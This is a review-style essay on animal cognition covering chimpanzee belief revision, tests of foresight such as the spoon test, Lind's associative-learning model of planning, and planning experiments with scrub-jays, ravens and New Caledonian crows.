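Philosophers who work on AI also use both approaches. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium at which the philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed three levels of agency: minimal, intentional and rational. Sebo associates the rational level mainly with adult humans, because it requires an agent to revise its beliefs and desires in light of reasons. At the same symposium, Clémence Bergerot, who studies reinforcement learning, argued that AI systems have agency-like capacities in varying degrees.

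### Passing a higher step and failing a lower one

If Tomasello's ladder is right, no animal should have a reflective tier without the executive tier it supervises. Chimpanzees seem at first to be a counterexample. In the 1990s, the psychologists Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson let a chimpanzee point at one of two dishes of sweets, then gave that dish to another chimpanzee and the remaining dish to the one that had pointed. The chimpanzees kept pointing at the dish with more sweets and so kept losing it. Apes can seek out information they know they lack, but here they failed to hold back a strong impulse, which is Tomasello's own example of executive work.

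The same chimpanzees did much better when numerals they had already learned replaced the sweets. So they had some executive control, but it was too weak to overcome the sight of food. This explanation reconciles their failure with the ladder. But if any failure at a lower tier can count as a weak tier rather than a missing one, then a single failed task is never evidence against the ladder, nor proof that an animal lacks a tier.

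In *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (2022), O'Madagain and colleagues showed apes and children two boxes that held rewards of different sizes and let them choose one. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show another window, where a lens could make the larger reward look smaller. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that apes and five-year-olds often responded to the conflict by peeking in from above before making a final choice, but three-year-olds did not. In a second experiment, a partner pointed to the box the participant had not chosen. Children of all ages tended to check, while chimpanzees ignored the disagreement.

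The three-year-olds responded when a partner disagreed, an ability near the top of the evolutionary ladder, but failed to check when their own evidence conflicted, an ability one rung lower. This fits Tomasello's timetable for children, but not the idea that abilities appear in the same order in children and in evolution. The evidence is modest because a child may look again when somebody disagrees without grasping any shared standard, and lenses may confuse three-year-olds for reasons unrelated to reflection.

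### Chimpanzees and undercut evidence

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested the half of Sebo's criterion for rational agency that concerns beliefs. An experimenter hid food in one of two places and gave a chimpanzee a clue pointing to one of them. The animal chose, received a clue pointing to the other place, and chose again. In the first experiment, the strong clue was seeing the food through glass and the weak clue was hearing something rattle in a box.

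*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk on this research, reports that in each of two experiments, the 15 chimpanzees changed their minds significantly more often when the weak clue came first than when the strong one did (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, both with *p* < 0.001). An animal that always followed the latest clue would have switched equally often in both orders. These results still do not require reflection, since a stronger clue could have more influence on an animal's choice without the animal reflecting on it.

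404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds* describes another experiment, which makes it less likely that the chimpanzees were simply tallying clues. They first received a weak clue that repeated an earlier one, such as the experimenter shaking the same box again, and then a new kind of clue, such as the sight of another piece of food dropping into a box. The new clues changed their choices significantly more often than the repeated ones did.

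The most demanding test used what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without supporting any alternative. In the visual version, a chimpanzee chose a place after seeing what looked like food through a blurry glass screen. The experimenter then brought out the screen, which either had a picture of an apple glued to it, so that the animal had probably seen only the picture, or had no picture, as a control. In the auditory version, the animal chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter then took out either a stone, which would explain the noise, or a leaf, which would not. The 22 chimpanzees switched their choice more often when the new information undercut the clue (χ² = 16.27, *p* < 0.001). The effect did not differ detectably between sight and sound (χ² = 0.11, *p* = 0.743).

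The leaf control shows that the chimpanzees were not just put off by seeing something inedible come out of the box. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate conflicting evidence metacognitively. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* contrasts this ability with "unreflective responsiveness to evidence", which even an amoeba shows when it follows a chemical trail to food.

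Other possibilities lie between the amoeba and reflection, however. Suppose a chimpanzee thinks the food is equally likely to be in either box, with a 20% chance that the first box also contains a stone. Either object would rattle. When the first box rattles, the chance that it holds the food rises from 50% to 83%. If a stone then comes out, the chance falls back to 50%, and even a faint clue in favour of the other box makes switching sensible. If a leaf comes out instead, the chance stays at 83%, because a leaf wouldn't rattle. An animal with a good model of what makes boxes rattle could get this right without thinking about its own beliefs. Tomasello might reply that apes go back and check their evidence, as they did with the lenses, which is harder to explain without some monitoring of the decision. But he also notes a rival view that apes monitor feelings such as uncertainty, rather than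 their beliefs.

A further experiment with 22 chimpanzees complicates the finding that they ignore a partner who disagrees. This time the partner was a competitor, and the subject could see whether the competitor's choice was based on evidence. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when the competitor had strong evidence and they had none than when the reverse was true. The result was only just significant (*z* = 2.02, *p* = 0.043), so the experiment needs repeating.

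The experiments support placing great apes above the level of simple impulse and choice, as Tomasello does, and they count against the view that only humans weigh evidence. They do not show that the step up to apes is abrupt, which would require giving the same test to animals on lower rungs. The nearest comparison so far, *Nonverbal Rationality?* (2025), found that two-year-old children, dogs and pigs all responded unselectively to signs of unreliability, but to different degrees.

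## How to tell foresight from learned habit

Animals often prepare for the future without foresight. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025) mentions migratory birds, which fly thousands of miles to better conditions, and female mammals, which wean one litter in readiness for the next. Inherited tendencies probably explain most of this behaviour, and learned habits could explain much of the rest. Psychologists have therefore tried to design tests that an animal could pass only with foresight.

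### Needs that an animal does not feel yet

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is the claim that only humans act for a future need they do not feel now. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis (1997) argued in *Mental time travel and the evolution of the human mind* that other animals, including great apes, live in a present limited by their current drives. They acknowledged that the evidence was indirect or anecdotal.

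The hypothesis suggests testing whether an animal prepares for a need it does not currently feel. Hunger is enough to explain why a hungry dog fetches a bone, but not why a dog that has just eaten its fill sets one aside for the morning. The second dog might still have an inborn urge to bury bones, so passing this test does not prove foresight. Nor does foresight require an unfelt need, since a hungry woman who books a table for the evening is planning. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, report that critics have raised both objections. They add that humans are not especially good at separating present needs from future ones, since people who shop while hungry buy too much. Hunger distorts these shoppers' plans, but they are still planning, because they are buying food for later in the week.

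### The spoon test

In 2005 the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed a test based on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party where the guests eat chocolate pudding, but she can't have any because she hasn't brought a spoon. The next evening she goes to bed holding a spoon. With no pudding in sight, she remembers a particular event and prepares for another like it. Tulving believed that only humans could do this. According to *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (Scarf, Smith and Stuart, 2014), he accepted that an animal passing such a test would "force the rejection" of his view.

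In the laboratory version, a subject meets a problem, such as a locked box, in one place. Later, in another place, it chooses one of several objects to take back. Associative learning could also produce the right choice, so Suddendorf and Corballis set out stricter criteria in 2010, each of which excludes a rival explanation.

| Criterion | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Only the first trial counts | Rewards on earlier trials taught the animal which object to choose |
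| The problem is new | The object gained its value in training or in earlier life |
| The animal chooses at another time and place | The sight of the problem prompts the choice |
| The animal succeeds with problems of different types | It has an inherited specialisation, such as hiding food |

When researchers count only the first trial, a success is also more likely to come from memory of one event and not from a learned general rule. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, gives the example of a rat that presses a lever for food. The rat may know that pressing brings a pellet without remembering that it has ever pressed the lever.

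Experiments often meet some of these criteria and not others. In a 2006 study by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, bonobos and orangutans chose their tools while they could see but not reach the apparatus. Scarf and colleagues think the sight of it may have prompted the choice. Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens chose with the box out of sight, but they had practised with the stone and went through many trials.

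Scarf and colleagues also object to the first-trial criterion. Researchers usually give children one trial and apes 14 to 17. Nobody can tell an ape that it will be going back to the apparatus in an hour, so it has to learn this by going back. That makes the criterion hard for apes to meet, but if it is relaxed, learned habit could again explain their success.

Zentall and his colleagues tried to avoid this problem, at least for memory. They first taught pigeons to peck a red light if they had just eaten and a green light if they had not. In a separate task, the pigeons learned that food followed pecks at vertical lines but not at horizontal ones. The researchers then unexpectedly inserted the choice between red and green into this second task. The pigeons chose correctly on more than 66% of these trials, and on more than 80% when the lines had led them to expect the opposite outcome. Zentall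 compares this to asking a person what they had for dinner last night. However, the pigeons had already learned to peck red after eating, and they could have scored well by carrying that habit into the new task, without recalling anything.

### Adults on a single unfamiliar trial

The criteria may require more than ordinary human planning involves. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, gave young adults one trial on a new problem without training. They saw a narrow tube with a bucket of chocolates at the bottom and foil over the top. In another room they could choose from four tools: one that could pierce the foil, a hook that could lift the bucket, and two useless strips of paper.

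Only 27% of the adults took exactly the two tools they needed. When Martin-Ordas told a new group that they could choose only once, the figure rose to 46%. People did better in both versions if the tube stayed in view, and every adult eventually got the chocolates. If apes had produced the same results, a strict critic could have concluded that most lacked foresight.

The scoring understates how well the adults did. In each version, 13% of them took all four tools, which counted as a failure although it is a sensible precaution. With them included, at least 40% of the adults left the room with both useful tools in the first version, and about 60% did in the second. The task is also harder than choosing one key for one lock. Even so, a good many adults did not think two steps ahead when a wrong choice had little consequence. So an animal that fails a single unfamiliar trial may still be capable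 of foresight. But the study is no reason to treat success after many rewarded trials as evidence of foresight.

Osvath (2016), in *Putting flexible animal prospection into context*, warns that researchers risk setting conditions for "true" future orientation that are irrelevant to human thinking. Corballis, one of the psychologists who set the conditions, later changed his mind and sided with researchers who think some animals can mentally travel in time, according to Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence*.

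### Knowing how things stand now

An animal might pass a spoon test with an accurate picture of the present and no thought of the future. In *Thinking in and about time*, Hoerl and McCormack (2018) distinguish two systems. A temporal updating system keeps a model of how things are now and changes it when new information arrives. A temporal reasoning system represents events as happening at different times and in a certain order. Hoerl and McCormack argue that animals have only the updating system, that children also start with only that system and gradually learn to reason about time, and that adults use both.

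Zentall describes a chimpanzee, trained to use symbols, who watched somebody hide food outside her enclosure. When another caretaker arrived later, she pointed to the symbol for the food and then toward the hiding place. She may have been remembering seeing the food hidden, but she could have done the same if she knew only that food was there now.

The same doubt applies to a child who takes a key back to a locked box. Martin-Ordas points out that the child may know that this key opens that box without imagining herself opening it later. Partly for this reason, Martin-Ordas used a problem with two tools, in which the solver has to work out what will happen first and what will happen next.

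In *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time*, Osvath and Kabadayi (2019) argue that the two systems are too confined to help explain how temporal cognition evolved. They also doubt that there are two systems, and complain that Hoerl and McCormack misdescribed the raven results. If only humans can reason about time, the distinction between updating and reasoning cannot explain why apes and ravens pass planning tests that monkeys fail. Hoerl and McCormack could answer that one updating system may be better than another, for example because it stores more or learns faster, but then those features would explain the difference, and the distinction would not. Kelly, Prabhakar and Khemlani (2019) think the distinction is useful, but question whether updating and reasoning are the only two processes in thinking about time.

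### Lind's associative model

The biologist Johan Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested how much a simulated animal could do without any model of the world, past, present or future. The animal stores two kinds of number, which change with experience.

The value of an action, *v*, is how good a particular response to a stimulus, such as taking a tool on seeing it, has proved to be. The value of a stimulus, *w*, is how good it has proved to encounter that stimulus. Some stimuli also have an inborn value, *u*, which never changes. Food has a high inborn value, while a tool or an apparatus has none.

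Suppose the animal perceives a stimulus, acts, and then perceives a second stimulus with inborn value *u*′ and learned value *w*′. Both stored numbers move toward the total value of the second stimulus:

change in *v* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

change in *w* = *α*(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

The learning rate *α* sets how far they move each time. At 0.5, each number covers half the remaining distance.

The animal then chooses among its possible actions. The probability that it chooses action *B* is

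exp(*βv*_B) / Σ exp(*βv*),

where the sum runs over all the actions available. The exploration parameter *β* sets how strongly the animal favours actions of high value. If *β* is 0, it chooses at random.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5, food has a value of 1, and all learned values start at 0. When the animal uses the tool at the apparatus and gets food, the apparatus's learned value rises to 0.5. It rises to 0.75 after a second rewarded use and to 0.875 after a third.

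Now the animal picks up the tool and reaches the apparatus. No food has appeared yet, but the apparatus has a learned value of 0.875, so the value of taking the tool rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.4375. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. A dog trainer's clicker works the same way, since a click that has often come before food becomes a reward itself.

Next, the experimenter offers the tool alongside three worthless distractors, with no apparatus in sight. If *β* is 5, the tool gets a weight of exp(5 × 0.4375), or about 8.9, and each distractor gets a weight of 1. The animal takes the tool 8.9/11.9 of the time, or about 75%, compared with 25% by chance. This is planning in the loose sense, although no part of the calculation represents the future.

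Without the second equation, the apparatus has no learned value, so nothing reinforces picking up the tool and the animal keeps choosing at random. Lind confirmed in simulations that this simpler kind of learning could not reproduce either the ape or the raven results. Researchers who rule out only the simplest form of associative learning may therefore still be seeing learned habit rather than foresight.

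### Why the tool keeps its value

In the model, the value of taking the tool can be higher after a spoon test than before it. Scarf and colleagues, following an argument of Osvath's, expected the value to fall during the test, because the animal cannot use the tool right after choosing it. If the waiting period is worth nothing, choosing the tool and then waiting does halve the value in the example, from 0.4375 to about 0.22. But after the wait the animal takes the tool again, this time with the apparatus in front of it, and the value rises to about 0.55.

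With more trials, the value of the apparatus approaches 1. If the value of taking the tool is *V* before a trial, it falls to *V*/2 after the choice and then rises to *V*/4 + 1/2. It settles at *V* = 2/3, where the fall and the rise are equal. If the animal can use the tool immediately, there is no fall, and the value settles at 1. The table shows the resulting choices, with *β* still at 5. In the last two rows, the tray also holds a less attractive piece of food with a value of 1/3.

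| What the tray holds | When the animal can use the tool | How often it takes the tool | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool and three distractors | After a wait | 90% | 25% |
| Tool, small food reward and three distractors | After a wait | 77% | 20% |
| Tool, small food reward and three distractors | At once | 95% | 20% |

In the last two cases, the animal usually passes up food it could eat now, which looks like self-control. In the model, this happens only because the tool has acquired a higher value than the small reward. Without the second equation, the animal would take the small reward 57% of the time and the tool only 11%.

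The length of the wait has little effect because Lind treats these values as long-term memories. A dog that has learned to put its toys in a basket does not forget how by the next day. A raven's success after 17 hours therefore shows that it remembers well, but is only slightly better evidence of foresight than success after 15 minutes.

### What the simulations reproduced

Lind applied the model to Mulcahy and Call's apes and to Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens. He gave each of 500 simulated animals about as much training and testing as the real ones had. He set the learning rate to 0.2, the exploration parameter to 1, and the values of the good and poor food to 6 and 2.

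The simulated animals chose the useful objects well above chance in both studies. Like the real apes, the simulated apes improved over the first two experiments and got worse in the third, when the tool changed from a tube to a hook. The simulated ravens chose well at first, less well when the tray also held a small reward, and almost perfectly when they could use the object immediately. They also did better than the simulated apes. Lind attributes this to training, since the ravens had 35 practice trials with one of the objects and had learned beforehand that the distractors brought no reward.

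The model did not fit the real ravens' behavior perfectly. They chose the stone more often than the simulated ravens did. When the useful object was a token they could exchange for food, the small reward tempted them more than the model predicted. Lind suggests that his simulated birds did worse with the stone because they started with no knowledge, whereas the real birds had grown up among people and objects.

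Lind's model fit the results worst in Mulcahy and Call's final experiment, where a failure matters most because they designed it to rule out this sort of explanation. New apes could get a reward by bringing the tool back, without having to use it. If apes in the earlier experiments had merely learned that carrying a tool leads to food, these apes should have learned it too. They brought back the right tool only 2 times out of 16, fewer than the model predicted. Lind replies that the connection between tool and reward was less clear here, and that the model would fit better if carrying a tool took the simulated ape more effort. That may be right, but he would be adjusting the model after seeing the result.

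Even a perfect fit would not show that apes and ravens work this way, because an animal with foresight would also prefer the tool to the distractors and get better with practice. Lind also had to guess several quantities, such as how much more the ravens liked the good food and how often they had handled the distractors. He claims only that nobody can rule out associative learning in these studies. As Barton and Barrett argue, a result merely consistent with one explanation cannot exclude plausible alternatives, and this applies to Lind's explanation too.

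Scarf and colleagues offer two other arguments against an associative account. First, success rates in Mulcahy and Call's first experiment ranged from 13% to 94%, whereas they argue that learning should have made the apes perform more alike. Second, monkeys learn associations well, yet six macaques failed a spoon test on all 17 trials. Neither argument is decisive, because animals that learn by the same rule can still differ in how much they explore, what they attend to and how readily they carry objects. Lind expects species to differ mainly in these ways, which would also help explain the differences that Hoerl and McCormack leave unexplained. But unless somebody measures these traits separately, researchers can use them to explain away almost any failure.

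The model does not yet cover acting for a need that isn't currently felt, because it has no states such as hunger or thirst. Lind thinks he could add them as internal stimuli. In *Can associative learning be the general process for intelligent behavior in non-human animals?*, Lind and Vinken (2021) ran a later version on a set of standard tests of animal intelligence, and in one test it succeeded only with an extra short-term memory.

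### Experiments that could separate the accounts

In most spoon tests, the right object is also the one with the best history of reward. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* describes a study that avoided this overlap by showing children a specific problem and then letting them choose between two objects that both had high value. In Lind's model, two tools with the same history are equally attractive, so an animal that relies on learned values should pick each one half the time, while an animal that anticipates the problem should pick the one that fits. The first choice matters most, because with enough practice an animal with a short-term memory could learn which tool to take after seeing each apparatus.

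Another test is to stop the box from giving food after training and let the animal discover this without handling the tool. In the model, the box then loses its value, but the value of taking the tool stays at 0.4375 because it changes only when the animal takes the tool again. The animal should therefore still take the tool about 75% of the time on its next choice, whereas an animal that knows what the tool is for should leave it. Researchers would have to look at choices made before any new reward or disappointment, which is why Lind recommends testing without rewards.

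Results from either test could count against Lind's model without showing foresight, because an animal with only an up-to-date model of the present would also know which problem is waiting and whether the box works.

| Test | Learned values only | Model of the present | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally valuable tools, one of which fits the problem | No preference | Takes the one that fits | Takes the one that fits |
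| The box has stopped working | Takes the tool | Leaves the tool | Leaves the tool |
| The box works now but will be gone when the animal returns | Takes the tool | Takes the tool | Leaves the tool |

Only the last test separates foresight from an accurate picture of the present, and it is the hardest to run with animals. An experimenter can tell a child that somebody is going to take the box away, but a raven would first have to learn that a signal predicts the box's removal. The signal might then change the raven's choices through ordinary learning rather than foresight.

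Brain recordings might help distinguish foresight from habit. Thom and Clayton cite a 2013 study by Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster, who recorded from rats' place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Before a rat set off for a remembered goal, these cells fired in sequences that traced the route it was about to take. This suggests that the rat represented places it had not yet reached, and Lind's model includes no such representation. But the rat was about to leave, while in a spoon test the animal must prepare for a problem it will not meet for hours.

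## Planning in jays, ravens and crows

Many corvids cache surplus food, hiding it and coming back for it later, in some species a whole season later. Researchers can use caching to study planning without first teaching a bird to use a tool, but the results are harder to interpret. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* notes that scrub-jays go on hiding food even when they get nothing back. An inborn urge can therefore explain why a jay hides food at all, so the evidence for planning has to come from which foods it hides and where.

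### Breakfast for scrub-jays

In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested whether western scrub-jays would store food for the next morning. *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes the experiment. Eight jays lived in cages with a room at either end. They went without food overnight, then spent two hours of the morning in one of the end rooms. One room always contained breakfast and the other never did. In the evenings the experimenters fed the birds powdered pine nuts, which are useless for storing. After three mornings in each room, the jays received whole pine nuts one evening and could hide them in trays of sand in both rooms. They hid three times as many in the room without breakfast as in the other.

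In a second experiment, Raby tested whether the jays had merely come to associate that room with hunger. The jays got breakfast every morning, with peanuts in one room and dog kibble in the other. When they could store both foods, they put more of each in the room that usually lacked it.

In each experiment the jays could hide food only once, so they could not have learned from the results of hiding it. In other experiments, jays hid and recovered food several times. In some of these experiments, a jay that had eaten one food until it no longer wanted any still stored that food if it was going to be short of it later. The jay seemed to act for a need it did not feel at the time, which only humans can do according to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. But Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, explain how the jays could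 have succeeded without looking ahead. A jay that recovers a food it wants may remember having stored it there, and so do the same next time.

Milius reports in *Bird Plans* that Thomas Suddendorf, who had criticised earlier experiments with other animals, called Raby's experiment the first test of animal planning "to make a strong case". He cautioned that it did not show jays imagine the future as people do, and Nicola Clayton, one of the experimenters, agreed.

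Scrub-jays seem to have the kind of memory such planning would need. Zentall describes an experiment in which jays hid wax worms, which they prefer but which go bad, and peanuts, which keep. The jays searched the worm sites more often after 4 hours than after 124 hours. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, add that jays can combine such memories with facts they learn only after hiding the food. Zentall cautions that a jay may keep its knowledge up to date, and so know the worms are bad by now without recalling the day it hid them.

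### A rule for spreading food

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested a simpler explanation of Raby's results. Jays may tend to hide a food away from the places where they have found that food before. This would spread their supplies more evenly, so that a thief who raided one place or took one kind of food could not get everything. Amodio and colleagues mention some support from the field, where American crows that gathered walnuts never hid them near the trees and carried some up to two kilometres.

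Raby's design could not separate this rule from planning, because each room had the same breakfast every time, so a food missing from a room one day would also be missing the next. Amodio and colleagues therefore provided food only on alternate days, while their Eurasian jays visited three compartments in turn over nine mornings. The table shows the schedule for a bird that found food on the first day.

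| Compartment | Days there | What the bird found | What its next visit should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 7 | Food, nothing, food | Nothing, on day 10 |
| B | 2, 5, 8 | Nothing, food, nothing | Food, on day 11 |
| C | 3, 6, 9 | Food, nothing, food | Nothing, on day 12 |

Three hours after the ninth visit, the bird could hide nuts in all three compartments. If it plans for the next day, it should choose A. If it looks further ahead, it should also use C. If it evens out its supplies, it should choose B, where it has found food only once.

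An earlier experiment followed the same timetable but alternated peanuts with macadamia nuts. Six jays completed it. One hid nothing, another hid a single nut, and a third hid 28 peanuts (8, 11 and 9 in the three compartments) and no macadamias. Only one jay, which hid just seven nuts, stored food as a planner would. Amodio and colleagues compared 13 statistical models, and the one in which each bird had a favourite food but no favourite compartment had a probability of 0.997.

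In the experiment with food and no food, the two jays that hid the most split their nuts 9, 8, 8 and 7, 8, 7 among the three compartments. The model with no preference for any compartment had a probability of 0.72, which is 4.5 times that of evening out (0.16) and 360 times that of planning (0.002). Shettleworth's rule of evening out therefore remains possible in this experiment, though it did badly in the other. Planning did badly in both.

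These results do not show that Raby was wrong about scrub-jays. Her birds went all night without food and then spent two hours in an empty room, whereas the Eurasian jays went about an hour and a half without food and spent 15 minutes in each compartment. Fifteen minutes with an empty bowl hardly amounts to missing breakfast. Wild jays would also rarely find a place where nuts appear and disappear on a two-day cycle. Amodio and colleagues add that their birds lived in a group and could see others using the same compartments. With one test for each of six birds, the experiments could have missed a modest effect, though probably not a very large one. The researchers asked for both their own study and Raby's to be repeated in the original species.

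Martin, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence for future planning in Canada jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, tested Canada jays with the procedure that had worked with scrub-jays. The Canada jays stored food in the place where food was usually available, the opposite of what the scrub-jays did. This counts equally against planning and against a rule for evening out supplies in Canada jays. The birds may have been drawn to a place where they had eaten. Martin and colleagues suggest re-evaluating complex cognition as an explanation of how jays store food.

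*Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* describes two experiments on whether jays hide food according to what a watching bird wants and can see. Neither found an effect, although earlier studies with very similar set-ups had. Protecting caches is a different ability from planning, but research on the two shares many methods, so these results are a reason to want more than one study behind any claim about jays.

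Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) model caching in detail in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*. Their model includes hunger, which the associative model of the last section left out. It also includes learning from reward and a memory of what the bird hid, where and when. None of these parts represents a future meal. Researchers can use a model like this to work out, before an experiment, what a bird without foresight should do.

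### Ravens with a stone and a token

Kabadayi and Osvath looked for planning beyond caching by testing ravens on using a tool and on bartering with people. Five hand-raised adult ravens took part, but only four did each task, because one male was too afraid of the tool box and one female had not been trained to barter.

For the tool task, each raven had five trials in which it learned that a stone of the right size opened the box, and it could also find out that some other objects did not. The next day it saw the box with food inside but had no stone. The experimenters took the box away while the bird watched. An hour later, in another place, they offered a tray with the stone and three useless objects, and 15 minutes after the bird chose, they brought the box back. Each raven had 14 trials but saw the baited box beforehand only on the first.

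The bartering experiment had a similar design. The ravens first had 35 trials in which they exchanged a token for food with an experimenter. The same experimenter then asked for the token when they had none. An hour later, a different person, who had never bartered with them, offered them the token along with three useless objects. The ravens could take three tokens in a row, one from each of three trays, before the first experimenter returned.

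Later tests lengthened the wait to 17 hours or added a piece of food to the tray. In the final test, the ravens walked past the box or the experimenter on their way to the tray and could use the object to get the reward right after choosing it. Only three birds took part in the later tool tests, because one female had worked out how to open the box without the stone.

| Test | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
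|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17-hour wait | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15-minute wait, food on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Reward close at hand, food on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The ravens did not always use the objects they chose. In the first test they solved the box on an average of about 11 of 14 trials, and they handed over 78% of the tokens they had taken.

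Kabadayi and Osvath rely heavily on the first trials. The five birds had eight first trials between them and chose the useful object every time. Birds choosing at random among four objects would do this about once in 65,000 attempts. In six of the eight trials, the birds then used the object. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that the choices did not come from habit. The first trials rule out a habit formed during the test, but the birds had earned food with the stone five times, or with the token 35 times, before the test began.

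The other main argument concerns self-control. When the tray held food and the reward was 15 minutes away, the ravens chose the tool about 74% of the time and the token about 73%, and otherwise took the food. When the reward was near, they took the useful object every time. Kabadayi and Osvath reason that if the tool were simply valuable in itself, the delay would make no difference. This rules out a fixed value, but the birds could still have learned the tool's value from what followed their choice, since the associative model also gives a higher score when the animal can use the tool at once. In the tests with a near reward, the ravens had also just passed the box or the experimenter, which could have prompted them. And if the tests ran in numbered order, these came last, when the birds had had more practice.

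### The only object with a history of reward

Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf argued more generally in 2017 that past reward alone could explain the ravens' choices, since the correct object on every tray was the only one that had ever brought the raven a reward. Osvath and Kabadayi rejected this criticism in a reply the following year.

One remedy is the stricter test from the last section, in which several objects have brought rewards. Children under five chose at random between two such objects, though they remembered which problem they had seen. So a child can pass the usual test but fail the stricter one, and a raven might too.

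Taylor and Suddendorf then joined researchers who had argued for planning in animals, including Clayton, to run the stricter test on birds. They preregistered their design and published the results in 2020 as *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle and colleagues). The researchers taught the crows three pairings of tool and apparatus. A stick got food out of a tube, a stone dropped onto a platform released food, and a hook went into a slot in a dispenser. The test would need only the stone and the hook, and neither pairing came from the crows' natural habits. Nobody has seen wild New Caledonian crows use stones as tools, and the dispenser did not require them to hook anything.

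Next the crows learned a sequence, using only the tube. A crow looked at the baited tube for one minute and then moved to the next compartment, where it could not see the tube. Five minutes later it could take one of five things: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, the door opened and it could go back to the tube. On some trials the experimenters reversed the foods, so that the tube held only apple and the tray offered meat. The best choice was then to take the meat rather than the stick. A crow had to get 7 out of 10 right on both kinds of trial before it could go on.

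Nine crows entered training. Three never learned to use the tools well enough, and two more failed the sequence. The remaining four took the test, in which they saw either the platform or the dispenser in place of the tube. They had never encountered this sequence with either apparatus, and the stick had recently earned the most reward, so a crow that relied on past reward should have taken the stick. Three crows chose the right tool on 9, 7 and 7 of 10 trials, and the fourth on 3.

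A crow choosing at random among five objects would get seven or more right less than once in a thousand attempts. But no crow ever took the ball or the apple, and Boeckle and colleagues worried that the birds had learned to ignore them. If the crows were choosing among only three objects, they would get seven or more right by luck about 2% of the time. Three of the four crows still did better than chance by that measure.

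A crow would score higher by chance if it discovered early in the test that the stick no longer worked and then guessed between the stone and the hook. It would score seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time, so only the crow that scored nine would stand out. The four crows together got 26 of 40 right, which such guessing would match or beat about 4% of the time. But a crow that had to find out about the stick should have improved during the test, and Boeckle and colleagues found no sign of learning over the ten trials.

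The order of the trials also leaves open an explanation other than planning. The trials alternated between the two new apparatuses, and the training trials had alternated too. Boeckle and colleagues point out that a crow could not succeed by repeating whatever had last brought food. However, a crow that started with the right tool could succeed by switching tools every time. A random order would remove this possibility.

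### The missing control

Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is an unlikely explanation, but say they cannot completely rule it out. The crows had learned that the stone goes with the platform. Five minutes after seeing the platform, a crow might take the stone because remembering the platform brings the stone to mind, without any thought of returning to the platform.

One proposed control is to let the crow see the apparatus and then watch the experimenter remove or destroy it. A crow that has only learned to associate the stone with the apparatus should still take the stone, while a crow that understands what the stone is for should take the apple. This control would not distinguish foresight from knowledge of the present, because a crow could choose the apple just by knowing that the apparatus is gone.

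Kabadayi and Osvath also took their box away in front of the ravens, but they counted taking the stone afterwards as planning, whereas in the proposed control with crows it would count as habit. Both interpretations can be right only if the ravens had reason to expect the box back and the crows have reason not to. According to the reported procedure, a raven had seen the box on at most two days by its first trial, so it had some reason to expect the box again, but not much. Experimenters running the control would therefore have to show the crows that the removal is final, perhaps by breaking the apparatus.

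### Delay, self-control and range

Corvid planning could vary by degree in how long a bird can wait, how well it resists food in the meantime, and how many kinds of problem it can prepare for.

The ravens performed no worse when the delay was longer. They chose the useful object on 193 of 200 occasions before a 15-minute wait and on 41 of 42 before a 17-hour wait, though scores this close to perfect leave little room for a difference to appear. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* reports that the jays likewise stored about as much food for recovery after 49 hours as after one. They may value near and distant meals alike, or they may not represent the delay at all. These experiments do not yet provide a way to measure how far ahead a corvid can plan.

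Self-control varies between situations and between birds. When food was on the tray and the reward was 15 minutes away, one raven took the token on 12 of 14 trials and another took it on 7. Much of this variation may come from differences in executive function rather than foresight.

The range of tasks corvids have passed is the best reason to think they have an ability more general than an instinct for hiding food. Three ravens succeeded at both tool and barter tasks, and three crows matched new tools to new problems. But the crows were not offered an attractive alternative, as the ravens were, and the ravens never had to choose between useful tools. The jay experiments tested another skill in other species. One bird passing all these tests would be much stronger evidence of a general ability than several species each passing different ones.

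Reviewers are cautious about the overall evidence. Zentall sees "some evidence" of planning in animals. In *Time in mind*, Pendleton and Clayton (2026) suggest that elements of the ability to think about time probably evolved under similar pressures in different species, but they leave open exactly how.

Four birds can be enough to show that an ability exists, because each bird can have many trials. If one crow reliably matched the tool to the problem under good controls, that crow had the ability, even if every other crow failed. But four birds are far too few to show how common the ability is. When three of four crows pass, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such crows that would pass is 19% to 99%. If the five crows that dropped out in training count as failures, the interval is 7% to 70%.

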